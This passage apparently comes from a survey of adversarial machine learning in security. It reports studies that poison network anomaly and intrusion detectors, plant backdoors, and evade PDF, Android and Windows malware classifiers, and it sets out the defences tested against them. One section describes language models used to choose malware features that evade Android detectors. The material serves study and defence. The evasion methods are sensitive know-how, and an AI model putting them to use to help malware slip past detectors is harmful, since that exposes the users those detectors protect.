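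When traffic on the attacked links grew by 5% a week, the detector missed 50% of floods after three weeks. With growth of 15% a week, it missed more than 70%. At 2% a week the attack took longer, but the detector still missed more than 50% within ten weeks. When growth was 1%, 2% or 5% a week, the detector discarded only about 5% of the added traffic. At 15% it discarded much more at first, but after a month it was too badly poisoned to detect that traffic either.

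If the weekly increases compound, three weeks at 5% raise traffic by almost 16%, slightly less than the 18% the attacker needed to reach the same miss rate in a single week. The main benefit of going slowly is that no week looks very different from the one before. Unlike the sphere-shaped detector described earlier, this one learns only from the previous week, so clean traffic from a month ago no longer limits how far the attacker can shift it.

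The evidence for the slow attack is weaker than for the one-week attack, because the researchers tested the slow attack on artificial traffic. The real Abilene data changed so much from week to week that the PCA detector often performed poorly even without poisoning. The researchers argue that steady artificial traffic is the best case for the detector, so an attack that works there should work elsewhere too. That is plausible, but the number of weeks the attack takes could be quite different on a real network.

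### A detector that ignores extreme values

The researchers' defence, ANTIDOTE, changes how the detector learns, whereas RONI tried to keep harmful examples out of the training data. It replaces PCA with PCA-GRID, an existing method that measures variation differently. Ordinary PCA uses the variance, which squares each value's distance from the average, so a few extreme values can dominate it. PCA-GRID uses the median absolute deviation:

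MAD = median of |rᵢ − median(r)|

For the values 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12, the median is 10 and the median absolute deviation (MAD) is 1. If an attacker changes the 12 to 60, both stay the same, while the standard deviation jumps from 1.6 to 22.6. The attacker would have to control half of the values to push the MAD as high as he liked. No efficient method is known for finding the direction with the largest MAD exactly, so PCA-GRID tries a grid of angles and narrows the search around the best one.

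ANTIDOTE also centres the data on a type of median and sets its alarm threshold with a new formula. The old formula assumed normally distributed residuals, but the real residuals included more extreme values. With PCA-GRID, it would have set the threshold far too low and flagged too much ordinary traffic. The new formula uses the median and the MAD to fit a Laplace distribution, which allows for more extreme values.

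Against the locally informed attacker, ANTIDOTE missed about half as many floods as the original detector at every level of added traffic. With 10% more traffic, it did better on most of the 144 flows, and both detectors were nearly perfect on the few where the original did better. Without an attack, ANTIDOTE was slightly worse at separating floods from normal traffic, though Nelson considers the difference insignificant, and it was already better when the attacker added 5%.

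ANTIDOTE also resisted the slow attack better. With weekly growth of 1% or 2%, it still missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks. With growth of 5% or 15%, the attack worked for a few weeks and then became less effective, because ANTIDOTE excluded more and more of the added traffic from its training data as abnormal.

The globally informed attack was the most effective against PCA but the least effective against ANTIDOTE. The attacker had perfect information about the traffic but calculated the attack for ordinary PCA. None of the attacks in the study was designed to beat ANTIDOTE. Nelson thought it unlikely that any poisoning strategy could defeat ANTIDOTE completely, but he left the worst case as an open question.

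### Backdoors and flipped labels

Most recent studies poison classifiers that learn from labelled connections. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors in a neural network by modifying a tiny share of its training data. The network learned to treat an unusual value of a feature, such as the duration of a connection, as a sign of benign traffic. The table shows how often brute-force attacks with that value then evaded detection, both before and after a repair called fine-pruning, which disables the neurons that react most to the value and briefly retrains the network on clean data.

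| Share of training data modified | Attacks missed | Attacks missed after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 28% | 3% |
| 0.002% | 79% | 1% |
| 0.005% | 100% | 26% |
| 0.010% | 100% | 1% |
| 0.050% | 100% | 1% |

The smallest share of modified connections that let every marked attack through was one in 20,000 (0.005%), and accuracy on ordinary traffic did not fall noticeably. The repair worked less well at that share, and Spelter and colleagues cannot fully explain why.

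They modified values in a dataset, so these figures, like those for disguised flows, are best read as upper estimates. The attacker only partly controls one of the most effective features, the total time between packets travelling back towards the sender.

Mislabelling training examples without adding a hidden mark seems to require altering a much larger share of them. In *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026), relabelling 5% or 10% of the attack examples as benign had no measurable effect on a small quantum classifier. At 15%, it missed 38.7% of attacks. The two studies used very different detectors, but it makes sense that wrong labels alone would require a larger share. When an attacker mislabels ordinary attack traffic, the many correctly labelled examples of similar traffic offset the wrong labels. Few or no correctly labelled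 examples carry a backdoor's mark, so there is little to offset what the network learns about it.

### Detectors trained by several parties

Organisations can also use federated learning to train a detector together without showing each other their traffic. Each party trains a model on its own data and sends only the model, or changes to it, to a server that combines them. A dishonest party fully controls its own examples and labels. *XFED* (2026), a study of federated learning in general, cites earlier research that found a successful attack typically requires about 20% of the parties.

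An attacker who compromises enough participants can severely reduce accuracy. *Distributed Federated Learning for Vehicular Network Security* (2025) simulated an attacker who flips every label at the 70 participants with the most accurate models. Average accuracy fell to 53%, about the same as guessing. This attacker needs to know which participants have the best models, so the study also tested choosing victims by their network connections, which an attacker might observe from radio signals.

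A smaller group of attackers may achieve little, because honest parties' contributions can dilute theirs. *BRFID* (Muallem, Kausar and colleagues, 2026) simulated three parties, one of which flipped up to 60% of its labels. If all three had the same amount of data, that was a fifth of all labels. The shared detector's accuracy stayed between 99.94% and 99.96%. But each party contributed 100 decision trees and the detector took a majority vote, so the honest parties' 200 trees could always outvote the attacker's 100. Muallem and colleagues expect a system that averages the parties' models to be more vulnerable, but have not yet tested one.

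They also suggest that the server could find the attacker by testing each party's model separately on the same trusted data. The attacker's model was only 84.33% accurate with 60% of its labels flipped, but it was still 99.82% accurate with 20% flipped, so the attacker would be hard to identify in the second case. The test might not reveal a party that planted a backdoor.

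## PDF and Android malware detectors attacked at several levels of knowledge

Researchers have attacked the same PDF or Android malware detector several times, changing only what the attacker knows, to measure how much that knowledge helps. These are all exploratory integrity attacks. Some researchers built working files, while others only edited lists of feature values, which is much easier.

### Keyword counts in PDF files

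A PDF file consists of objects such as pages, fonts, images and scripts, and keywords identify what each object is. In 2013 Biggio and colleagues tried their gradient attack on detectors that count how often each of about 100 keywords occurs. They used 500 malicious and 500 benign files, half of them for training. The attacker could add up to 50 keywords but remove none, since removing an object can corrupt a PDF.

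An attacker with perfect knowledge had the trained detector. An attacker with limited knowledge knew only the features and the type of classifier, and trained a surrogate on 100 files labelled by the target detector. The detectors' thresholds allowed a false positive rate of 0.5%.

One target was a linear support vector machine (SVM), which adds up weighted features as the toy filter does, with weights chosen to leave the widest possible gap between the two classes. An attacker with perfect knowledge almost always evaded it with 5 to 10 extra keywords, repeatedly adding the most benign-looking one. The attacker with limited knowledge succeeded only slightly less often.

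A neural network at first seemed much safer, in large part because the first attack was weak. The network's score was nearly flat around most malicious files, so the gradient gave the attack no direction and it stopped early. The attack succeeded far more often when Biggio and colleagues added their term that rewards resemblance to benign files.

They changed only the keyword counts and produced no PDFs. They considered it straightforward to make files that matched the counts.

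### PDFrate at four levels of knowledge

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (2014), Šrndić and Laskov attacked PDFrate, a research service then online that scored any PDF a visitor submitted. PDFrate measured 202 features, such as the file's size, the number of fonts and the length of the author's name. A random forest of 1,000 decision trees then voted, and the score was the share of trees that voted "malicious".

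PDFrate's designers had described 135 of its features. Šrndić and Laskov found a way to change 68 of these in a real file, though they could only increase 33 of them. They classified attackers by whether they had good knowledge of the features, the training data and the classifier, and tested the four combinations in which the attacker knows the features. An attacker who didn't know the training data collected their own files, and one who didn't know the classifier used an SVM instead.

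One method was a mimicry attack, in which the attacker copies as many feature values as he can from a benign file into his malicious file. He does this with 30 benign files and submits only the version that scores best on his own copy of the detector. The other method was the gradient attack with the resemblance term, which works on an SVM but not on a random forest.

The 100 malicious files disguised for the attacks came from PDFrate's own training data, which made evasion harder. Before the attacks, PDFrate gave 97 of them a score of 100%. The table shows the median score after each attack.

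| What the attacker knows | Mimicry | Gradient attack |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 42% | 34% |
| Features and classifier | 37% | – |
| Features and training data | between 29% and 42% | 29% |
| Features, training data and classifier | 28% | – |

With a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of the files would have passed in every test except mimicry with the features alone.

The best attack with knowledge of all three components beat the best attack with knowledge of the features alone by only 6 percentage points. This is surprising because the less informed attacker had a poor surrogate, which classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly. Attackers without PDFrate's training data found it harder to predict their results. When an attacker knew the classifier but trained a copy on his own data, the copy gave the disguised files a median score of 18%, while PDFrate gave them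 37%. When he trained it on PDFrate's data, the medians were 29% and 28%.

Šrndić and Laskov conclude that knowing the features matters most to an attacker. But all their attackers knew the public features, so the experiment shows only that other knowledge added little. It did not test an attacker who lacked those features. Even the best-informed attacker was not fully white-box, because a third of PDFrate's features remained secret.

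### From feature values to real PDFs

Šrndić and Laskov submitted real files to PDFrate, which searched the whole file for patterns. PDF readers skip some parts of a file, so text added there changed the features PDFrate extracted but not what the file did on the victim's computer. Wepawet, a separate analysis service, still recognised every modified file as malicious. A defender who knows about this method can easily spot it.

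The attack methods sometimes specified properties that no file could have. In one case, the gradient attack specified a file size of minus 426,760 bytes and an author's name with eleven characters but a length of zero. Šrndić and Laskov's program built the nearest valid file it could, and such approximations were usually good enough.

PDFrate's designers had considered an attack that gives the most important features random values typical of benign files. It worked well when Šrndić and Laskov edited the feature lists, but it had little effect when they built the PDF files, because they could directly change only five of the ten most important features and each change also altered other features.

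The designers had proposed defending against this attack by adding malware altered in the same way to the training data. This worked against the attack they expected, but the retrained detector was less than 10% accurate against the mimicry attack. Retraining on mimicry examples stopped that attack too. The defence therefore depends on guessing the attacker's method correctly.

### EvadeML

Xu, Qi and Evans (2016), in *Automatically Evading Classifiers*, studied an attacker who does not know the exact features, the training data or the classifier. The attacker can submit any number of files and see their scores, and has a rough idea that the detector examines the structure of a PDF. The defender does not react to the queries.

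EvadeML uses genetic programming, a search method modelled on evolution. It randomly changes copies of a malicious PDF by deleting objects or inserting ones from benign files. It then keeps the copies that the detector scores as least malicious and changes them again, for up to 20 generations.

Many random changes break the malware, so EvadeML also opens each copy with a real PDF reader in an isolated virtual machine. It keeps only the copies that try to contact the same internet addresses as the original. Xu and colleagues had considered using Wepawet, but it could recognise malicious code even when the file no longer ran that code. Šrndić and Laskov's check, which relied on Wepawet, was therefore weaker, although their changes were much less likely to break the malware.

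Xu and colleagues started with 10,980 malicious PDFs and kept 500 that worked in their test environment and were caught by both target detectors. One target was Šrndić and Laskov's reconstruction of PDFrate. The other was Hidost, an SVM with 6,087 features that record which objects appear where in a document's structure. Hidost's designers intended it to resist evasion, and in their strongest test the number of malicious files it missed out of 5,000 rose only from 28 to 30.

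EvadeML found evasive variants of all 500 files for each detector. On one desktop computer, this took an average of 16 minutes per file for PDFrate and 5 minutes for Hidost. Most of that time was spent checking that the variants still worked, at about 1,000 an hour, which suggests that the attacker needed only about 250 queries per file for PDFrate and 80 for Hidost.

A single page insertion was enough to get 155 of the 500 files past PDFrate. In a similar example, new pages lowered a file's score from 99.8% to 43%, mostly because they raised the number of fonts from 0 to 70. Most of the malicious PDFs in the training data had no fonts because their authors had not bothered to include any text. PDFrate had therefore learned to treat missing fonts as a sign of malware, although leaving out text does not make a PDF dangerous.

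For 388 of the 500 original files, a version made to evade Hidost also evaded PDFrate, so an attacker with a copy of Hidost would not have needed to query PDFrate. Versions made to evade PDFrate also evaded Hidost for only two of the originals. Changing a document's structure also changes many of the counts and positions that PDFrate measures, but an attacker can change those counts and positions without affecting the structural features that Hidost uses.

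EvadeML relies heavily on the detector's exact scores, and Xu and colleagues think that hiding them or adding noise might make the search infeasible. They do not consider this a solution, because an attacker could still develop evasive files using a similar detector.

### Drebin and its hardened version

Drebin, the Android detector that Suciu and colleagues poisoned, examines an app without running it. It reads the manifest, a file that lists the app's components and requested permissions, and searches the compiled code for sensitive system functions and network addresses. A linear SVM then scores the app much as the toy filter scores an email, by adding the weights of the items it contains to a constant. Drebin labels the app malicious if this score, f(x), is at least 0.

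Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, attacked Drebin in five scenarios with increasingly capable attackers:

- The attacker does not change his malware.
- He runs it through DexGuard, a commercial tool that makes an app's code hard to read, without knowing anything about Drebin.
- He knows the features and has his own collection of apps, and he adds the features that are most typical of benign apps.
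- He also knows the learning algorithm and trains a surrogate.
- He knows everything, including the weights.

DexGuard did little harm to Drebin, which still caught at least 90% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%, partly because the tool leaves the manifest almost unchanged. An attacker with perfect knowledge reduced the detection rate to 60% by changing just two features. An attacker who only imitated benign apps needed more changes, but after enough of them, the malware had nearly the same features as benign apps, and no classifier that used those features could have told the two apart.

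Two changes were enough because Drebin gave a few features very large weights, the same weakness that Lowd and Meek had found in their maximum entropy spam filter. Demontis and colleagues therefore trained a hardened version, called Sec-SVM, with a limit on every weight:

minimise ½ Σ wₖ² + C Σ max(0, 1 − y · f(x)), subject to lower limit ≤ wₖ ≤ upper limit

Here wₖ is the weight of feature k, y is 1 for malware and −1 for benign apps, and C sets the penalty for wrong or uncertain answers on the training apps. Without the limits, this is the formula for an ordinary SVM.

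The largest weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary version and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. An attacker who could lower his score by 2.5 with one change against the ordinary version would need at least five changes to lower it as much against Sec-SVM. In the test with perfect knowledge, 15 changes reduced Sec-SVM's detection rate to 60%. Demontis and colleagues describe this as roughly a tenfold improvement, though 15 changes is 7.5 times the two needed against the ordinary version. Without an attack, Sec-SVM detected slightly less malware than the ordinary version.

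The DexGuard test used real apps, but in the three scenarios with a better-informed attacker, Demontis and colleagues edited only the feature lists. They argued that changing many features of a real app is difficult because a single mistake can stop it from working. If so, needing 15 changes would seriously hinder an attacker.

### Conditions for a working attack

Pierazzi and colleagues examined what it takes to turn a change of features into a working program. They set four conditions for an attack in the problem space:

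- **Available transformations:** The attacker uses only changes that he can actually make, such as adding code.
- **Preserved semantics:** The altered item still does what he needs it to do. No general method can prove that two programs behave the same, so he relies on a set of tests.
- **Plausibility:** The item looks genuine to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing:** The disguise survives ordinary clean-up before classification, such as the removal of code that never runs.

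The attacker then looks for a sequence of changes T that meets all four conditions and gives his program z the lowest score:

minimise f(φ(T(z))) = f(x + δ + η)

Here φ computes a program's features, x is the original feature list and δ is the change the attacker wants. The last term, η, stands for side-effect features, which change only because the program has to remain valid. For example, an attacker who adds a call to a system function may also have to add code that prepares its inputs, and this code has its own features. These can make the program look more or less suspicious, and the attacker usually cannot calculate their effect in advance.

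Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a working attack can exist only if some permitted change to the feature list evades the detector. Such a change does not guarantee an attack by itself, but an attack is certain to exist if the attacker can also produce every permitted feature change exactly in a real item. Attackers can do this with images, where they can set each pixel separately, but rarely with software.

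A defender who showed that no permitted feature change evades the detector would also rule out every working attack. But a successful attack on feature lists, like those of Biggio and colleagues and Demontis and colleagues, doesn't prove that a working file or app with those features exists.

The attacks on real files also differ on the four conditions. The last column describes an attack on Drebin that Pierazzi and colleagues designed to meet all four.

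| Condition | Šrndić and Laskov | EvadeML | Pierazzi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | Adding text that PDF readers skip | Inserting, deleting and replacing objects | Adding code from benign apps |
| Preserved semantics | Wepawet still recognises the malware | The file contacts the same addresses | The added code never runs |
| Plausibility | Obvious to an informed analyst | The file opens in a PDF reader | The code comes from real apps |
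| Robustness to preprocessing | Fails if the detector skips the same text | Weak if the detector ignores features such as fonts | Meant to survive the removal of unused code |

For this attack, they assumed perfect knowledge and used about 170,000 apps from 2017 and 2018. Their program added pieces of code from benign apps to malware until the detector's score was low enough. It limited new permissions because too many would have looked suspicious.

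Every app the program managed to build evaded its target, whether Drebin or Sec-SVM, and building one typically took a few minutes. This 100% success rate excludes apps on which the code-moving software crashed. Pierazzi and colleagues checked that the altered apps installed and started on an emulated phone, but did not test everything the apps could do.

Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, but this hindered the attack less than Demontis and colleagues had hoped, since each piece of code can add several features at once. The hardening also reduced detection more in this test. Before any attack, the ordinary version caught 5,330 of 5,952 malicious apps (90%), while Sec-SVM caught only 4,108 (69%).

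### Language models and newer Android attacks

Attackers can now use general-purpose language models to choose which features to change. In *LLM-Driven Feature-Level Adversarial Attacks on Android Malware Detectors*, Lan and Nait-Abdesselam (2025) used two models. The first adds a feature to a malicious app's Drebin feature list. The second classifies the new list without being told what changed, and gives an explanation if it still labels the app malicious. The first model then uses the explanation to add another feature or replace the last one. Once the second model labels the list benign, the attacker tries it on the real detector.

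The second model serves as a surrogate that the attacker does not have to train. Both models could look up Android's developer documentation. GPT-4o recognised 80% of malicious apps from their features without it and 97% with it. The attack is gray-box because the attacker knows the features and the general training process but not the training data, the type of classifier or its parameters.

Lan and Nait-Abdesselam tested the attack on three detectors trained on Drebin features and compared it with two earlier attacks, EvadeDroid and HIV. The table shows how often each attack succeeded.

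| Attack | Linear SVM | Decision trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvadeDroid | 82% | 80% | 85% |
| HIV | 91% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o in both roles | 89% | 86% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash in both roles | 97% | 97% | 98% |

The first model needed about three attempts per app on average. These attempts were exchanges between the two language models, so they would not have alerted the detector's owner. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are now old, and newer models might do better.

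After Lan and Nait-Abdesselam added 200 of the altered feature lists to the training data, the attack's success rate fell by an average of 31 percentage points against the SVM and 33 against the neural network. The attack still worked about 62% of the time against both. The added examples came from the same attack used in the test, so the defence may help less against a different attack, as happened with PDFrate.

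The 97% success rate was measured on feature lists rather than working apps. Lan and Nait-Abdesselam let the models only add features, reasoning that this leaves the malware's behaviour intact. An attacker would still have to build an app with those features, and the side effects could make it look suspicious again.

*DroidBreaker* (2026) instead presents attacks that modify the apps themselves. In the white-box version, the attacker knows how the detector computes its features and score, and he uses gradients to choose his changes. In the black-box version, he knows neither the features nor the model's parameters, so he submits modified apps and improves them with a genetic algorithm. Both versions first narrow down which components to change, which makes the search much more efficient. Like EvadeML, the black-box version needs the detector's score, so it would not work in the same form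 against a product that returns only a verdict.

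## A Windows malware pipeline attacked with growing knowledge

The PDF and Android studies each attacked one classifier. An antivirus product usually combines several detectors, and an attacker may know some of them but not others. Ponte and colleagues built a Windows malware detector with three stages and tested how much an attacker gains from knowing the first stage, the second or both. They used attacks from earlier research on single detectors.

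### Static and dynamic analysis

Static analysis examines a file without running it. A detector can use the file's headers, text strings and lists of system functions, or its raw bytes. This is quick, but malware can keep its real code compressed or encrypted until it runs.

Dynamic analysis runs the program in an isolated environment and records what it does, such as which files it opens and which websites it contacts. It is much slower than static analysis. Ponte and colleagues recorded behaviour with an emulator, a program that imitates Windows and needs less computing power than a full virtual machine. Recording still took 8.1 seconds per file, compared with about 0.26 seconds for extracting static features. Dynamic analysis can also miss harmful actions, because some malware detects the test environment and delays them until the recording is over.

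### Attacks on single static detectors

MalConv is a neural network that reads up to the first 2 MB of a program as raw bytes. Attackers who have the network can calculate its gradient, but they can't change a byte in small steps, because the 256 possible values have no meaningful order. MalConv represents each byte value as a list of eight numbers, so attackers calculate which change to that list would lower the malware score, then pick a real byte whose list is close to the result. They alter only bytes that the program never uses, so the malware still works.

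In two white-box studies, attackers evaded the MalConv network by adding bytes to malicious files. In *Adversarial Malware Binaries* (Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues, 2018), 60% of malicious files evaded detection after the attacker added 10,000 bytes to each, less than 1% of what the network reads. Kreuk, Barak and colleagues (2018), in *Deceiving End-to-End Deep Learning Malware Detectors using Adversarial Examples*, reported about 99% evasion with fewer than 1,000 added bytes. Both groups trained their own copies of MalConv on fewer than 15,000 files.

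Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, repeated the test on a copy trained on 12.5 million files. Their version of the attack by Kolosnjaji and colleagues never succeeded. A different attack, which calculates the gradient only once, succeeded 71% of the time with 10,000 added bytes, compared with 33% against a copy trained on the public EMBER collection and 1% against a copy trained on about 8,600 files. More training data therefore made the network easier to fool. They suggest that the network learned more about byte sequences from the larger training set, which makes a single gradient more informative.

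These attacks transferred poorly to other models. In tests by Suciu, Coull and Johns, at most 2 of 400 altered files also fooled a copy of MalConv trained on other data. *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) found that attacks on byte-level networks did not affect a decision-tree classifier that used EMBER features, because byte statistics are only a small part of those features.

GAMMA, a black-box query attack, works on both kinds of detector. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2020), in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware*, add content from benign programs to the malware, where it never runs. A genetic algorithm, like the one in EvadeML, searches for the best mixture:

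minimise f(x ⊕ s) + λ · C(s), with at most T queries

Here x is the malware, s lists how much to add from each of 75 pieces of benign content, and x ⊕ s is the resulting program. The detector's score is f, C measures how much content the attacker has added, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to size. EvadeML had to run every variant to check that it still worked. GAMMA skips this step because the added content doesn't change what the program does.

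| Malware detected | Decision trees | MalConv |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 95% | 69% |
| After 500 queries that return scores | 14% | 4% |
| After 500 queries that return only labels | 21% | 4% |
| After 30 queries that return only labels | 31% | 4% |

Hiding the score therefore gave little protection. An attacker who sees only labels can add a lot of benign content until the file passes, then use more queries to shrink it. The files in the table grew by roughly 0.5 to 1.2 MB.

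Demetrio and colleagues also sent VirusTotal 200 files disguised to evade the decision trees. The average number of antivirus products that flagged a file fell from 46.6 to 34.5. Adding random bytes instead reduced it to 40.8, so almost half of the drop did not depend on the choice of content. They expect GAMMA to fail against dynamic analysis because it does not change how the program behaves.

### The Cylance bypass

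In 2019 the Australian company Skylight Cyber bypassed CylancePROTECT, a commercial antivirus product that used a neural network. Its researchers had analysed the product's engine and model, so this was not a black-box attack. According to SC Media, CylancePROTECT missed almost 90% of 384 modified malicious files. *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the CERT Coordination Center's vulnerability note VU#489481, gives the reported success rate as about 85%. Cylance's own tests found a success rate of 50%.

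Skylight needed detailed knowledge to find the weakness, but CERT warned that unsophisticated attackers could exploit it without rewriting their malware. After a well-informed attacker publishes a method that works on most files, others can use it without knowing anything about the model.

Cylance released a patch within three days. It removed the features that were easiest to manipulate and added checks for tampering. CERT thought the remaining features would almost certainly still give attackers enough freedom, although it based this on experience with image recognition and knew of no public evidence about program files. It advised developers to keep using signatures and other traditional methods alongside machine learning.

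### OBELISK's three stages

The first stage of OBELISK, the detector that Ponte and colleagues built, uses signatures. These are rules written by specialists, unlike the worm signatures that Polygraph learned. Each rule contains byte patterns and a condition for raising an alarm. Ponte and colleagues collected public rules and discarded any that flagged a benign training file, which left 236. An allowlist identifies 2,648 Windows system files as benign.

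The second stage is a static model made of 1,000 decision trees that use EMBER features. The third is Nebula, a neural network that reads the emulator's reports of what a program did.

In the standard version, the static model can block a file but cannot clear it, so every file it doesn't block goes to the emulator. Most benign programs therefore pass through all three stages, and the average verdict takes at least 4 seconds. Like the typical product described earlier, the faster versions have a lower and an upper threshold, here δ and 1 − δ, on the static model's estimate of the probability that a file is malware. Only files that score between the two go to the dynamic model.

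A larger δ sends fewer files to the emulator. Ponte and colleagues tried 12 values of δ, from 0.0001 to about 0.037, in each of three versions of the system. The first version used models trained on all the data. The second trained the static model only on files that the signatures and allowlist had not classified. The third also trained the dynamic model only on files that the static model had not classified confidently. Together with the standard system, these made 37 configurations.

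When there was no attack, training on fewer reports reduced detection performance only slightly. The third version with the largest δ trained its dynamic model on 3,373 reports instead of 67,611, and still caught about 96% of malware at a false positive rate of about 1%.

### Four attackers

All four attackers carry out exploratory integrity attacks on the whole system.

| Threat model | Signatures | Static model | What the attacker prepares his files against |
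|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unknown | unknown | A public decision-tree model |
| 2 | known | unknown | The real signatures and the public model |
| 3 | unknown | known | The real static model |
| 4 | known | known | The real signatures and the real static model |

The first attacker is black-box. The other three are gray-box because they don't know the dynamic model. The third and fourth also don't know OBELISK's thresholds and must choose their own. Ponte and colleagues consider partial knowledge realistic because antivirus companies often install signatures, and sometimes static models, on customers' computers while running dynamic analysis on their own servers.

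Ponte and colleagues started with 700 malicious files, 100 from each of seven types, such as ransomware and keyloggers. Each attacker disguised the files with GAMMA or by adding up to 1.5 KB at the end, using at most 500 queries to their own copy or substitute, and then sent the disguised files to OBELISK. A file counted as evading detection if any of its disguises worked. This is a worst case for the defender, because a real attacker might not know which disguise to send.

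Among disguises that worked in the attacker's own tests, the share that also fooled the complete system rose from threat model 1 to threat model 4. A better-informed attacker can test against the actual components, so these tests predict the result more accurately.

### Why secret signatures stop attacks

In the standard system, signatures stopped about 75% of attacks when the attacker did not know them and about 25% when he did. Knowing the static model made no visible difference to these figures. The third attacker had an exact copy of this model, the more sophisticated component, but the signatures still stopped most of his files.

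These signatures are much less effective against ordinary malware. They correctly identified about 13% of all the test files, or a little over a quarter of the malicious ones. This is close to the 25% of attacks that they stopped even when the attacker knew the signatures. Most of that 25% may be malware that matched a signature before the attack, since an attacker who only adds content cannot remove the match. The rest of the 75% would then be files that matched only because of the added content.

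*Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems* (Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which benign content triggered a signature. One rule has an exception that prevents it from flagging a harmless program. When GAMMA copied only fragments of that program into malware, the exception no longer applied and the rule raised an alarm. An attacker who checked that the complete program raised no alarm could not have foreseen this.

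Adding content can also help an attacker get past signatures. *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024), a study of an earlier pipeline, found that some signature rules apply only to files within certain size limits, so an attacker can avoid them by enlarging the malware. Even so, signatures stopped more of the altered files than dynamic analysis did.

The 75% is fragile protection. Anyone could have downloaded OBELISK's signatures, and the first and third attackers failed to avoid them only because the threat model assumes they didn't look. One of the test's two collections of benign content never triggered a signature, so even an uninformed attacker might avoid them by luck.

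### The price of saving computation

The standard system was the most robust under almost every threat model. Filtering weakened the others in two ways.

First, it let the attacker skip a stage. If he disguises a file well enough that the static model gives it a 2% probability of being malware, OBELISK with the largest δ, about 0.037, passes the file as benign without running it. With a δ of 0.003, or in the standard system, the file goes to the dynamic model, which has a chance to catch it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports that fooling one learned component can also undermine Gmail's scanner.

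Second, a dynamic model trained on less data was worse at catching attacks that had passed the first two stages. The one trained on 3,373 reports stopped virtually none of them, although its system had performed well on ordinary files. A developer who measured only accuracy on ordinary files would have missed the problem.

All three versions were most robust at intermediate values of δ. At a δ of about 0.003, even the version with the least training data detected, on average, more than 90% as many attacks as the standard system. Ponte and colleagues recommend that configuration to defenders with no dominant constraint, and the standard system to those who can wait several seconds for a verdict.

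### Attacks that slow the system

The attacks also made OBELISK slower. Added content makes files larger, so extracting their features takes longer, and each disguised file that reaches the emulator adds several seconds. An attack can therefore delay other people's files even if the dynamic model catches the malware.

This side effect of an integrity attack suggests a way to mount an exploratory availability attack. The attacker would send many files that the static model cannot classify confidently, so that they pass to the dynamic stage. By the timings above, recording a file's behaviour there takes about 30 times as long as extracting its static features. Ponte and colleagues plan to study whether this could overload the dynamic stage, but have not tested it.

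The standard system already runs nearly every benign program, so an attacker could burden it with a flood of ordinary harmless files without disguising them. To burden a system with two thresholds, the attacker would have to produce files whose scores fall between them.

### What the pipeline tests left out

None of the attacks targeted the dynamic model, because Ponte and colleagues found no stable public tools for doing so. They also did not test attackers who use OBELISK's own verdicts to improve a disguise, because waiting for the emulator at each step would have taken too long. At about 8 seconds per query, 500 queries take a little over an hour, and repeating this for 700 files one after another would take more than a month for each configuration. But an attacker with only one file to disguise could easily wait an hour.

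Ponte and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper limit on OBELISK's robustness. They also left out files that crashed the analysis, although a real product has to classify those too. *SLIFER* treated such files as benign because blocking them caused too many false alarms.

### A detector that adapts to new malware

OBELISK's models stay fixed after training. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, attacked AdvDA, a static detector that retrains as malware changes. Each month it learns from a fixed set of older files and 500 labelled recent ones, by minimising

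loss on old files + λ₁ · loss on recent files + λ₂ · difference between their features

The last term pushes the network towards features that are similar in old and recent files, so that what it learned from the old files still applies to the recent ones. AdvDA converts each program into an image and classifies it with a network originally trained on photographs.

The white-box attacker knows the whole network and uses its gradient to change every pixel slightly. He edits only the image, so the result may not correspond to any working program. The black-box attacker knows that the detector uses images and sees its score for each file he submits. He uses MalGuise, an attack that rearranges how a real program calls its functions without changing what the program does.

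The white-box attack on AdvDA always succeeded, while the black-box attack, MalGuise, succeeded 13% of the time. The white-box attacker edited features, but MalGuise had to produce working programs, so this gap does not measure the value of knowledge. MalGuise evaded MalConv more than 90% of the time in the same study, so it is not weak in general. Li and colleagues think AdvDA resists it because MalGuise changes only small, scattered parts of the image.

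They then retrained AdvDA on examples of each attack. The table shows averages over five months and three false positive rates. The white-box column covers the stronger of two attacks, which changes each pixel by up to 8 steps out of 255.

| Training | White-box attack succeeds | MalGuise succeeds | Malware detected without an attack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% | 0.24 hours |
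| Pixel changes of up to 2 steps | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% | 0.90 hours |
| Pixel changes of up to 8 steps | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% | 0.90 hours |
| MalGuise on recent files | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% | 0.76 hours |
| MalGuise on old and recent files | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% | 18.40 hours |

Robustness to one attack did not carry over to the other. Training on MalGuise gave no protection against pixel changes. Training on pixel changes made little difference to MalGuise, and the drop from 12.9% to 10.2% is well within the variation between months. Robustness also did not carry over fully to stronger versions of the same attack. Training on changes of up to 2 steps reduced the success of equally small changes to 3.2%, but changes of up to 8 steps still succeeded about three quarters of the time.

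A detector that withstands a white-box attacker may still fail against a less informed one who can make changes that the white-box test did not cover. Here the test covered small changes to all the pixels, while MalGuise makes larger changes to a few.

The attacks may succeed more often on typical malware than they did in these tests. To compare the detectors fairly, Li and colleagues attacked only files that all nine versions had already caught, so the sample favours malware that is easy to recognise. They suggest running two detectors, one hardened against each attack, and blocking a file if either flags it. They have not tested this combination, which would also block every benign file that either detector wrongly flags.

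## Gmail's file-type model: public weights, then a secret key

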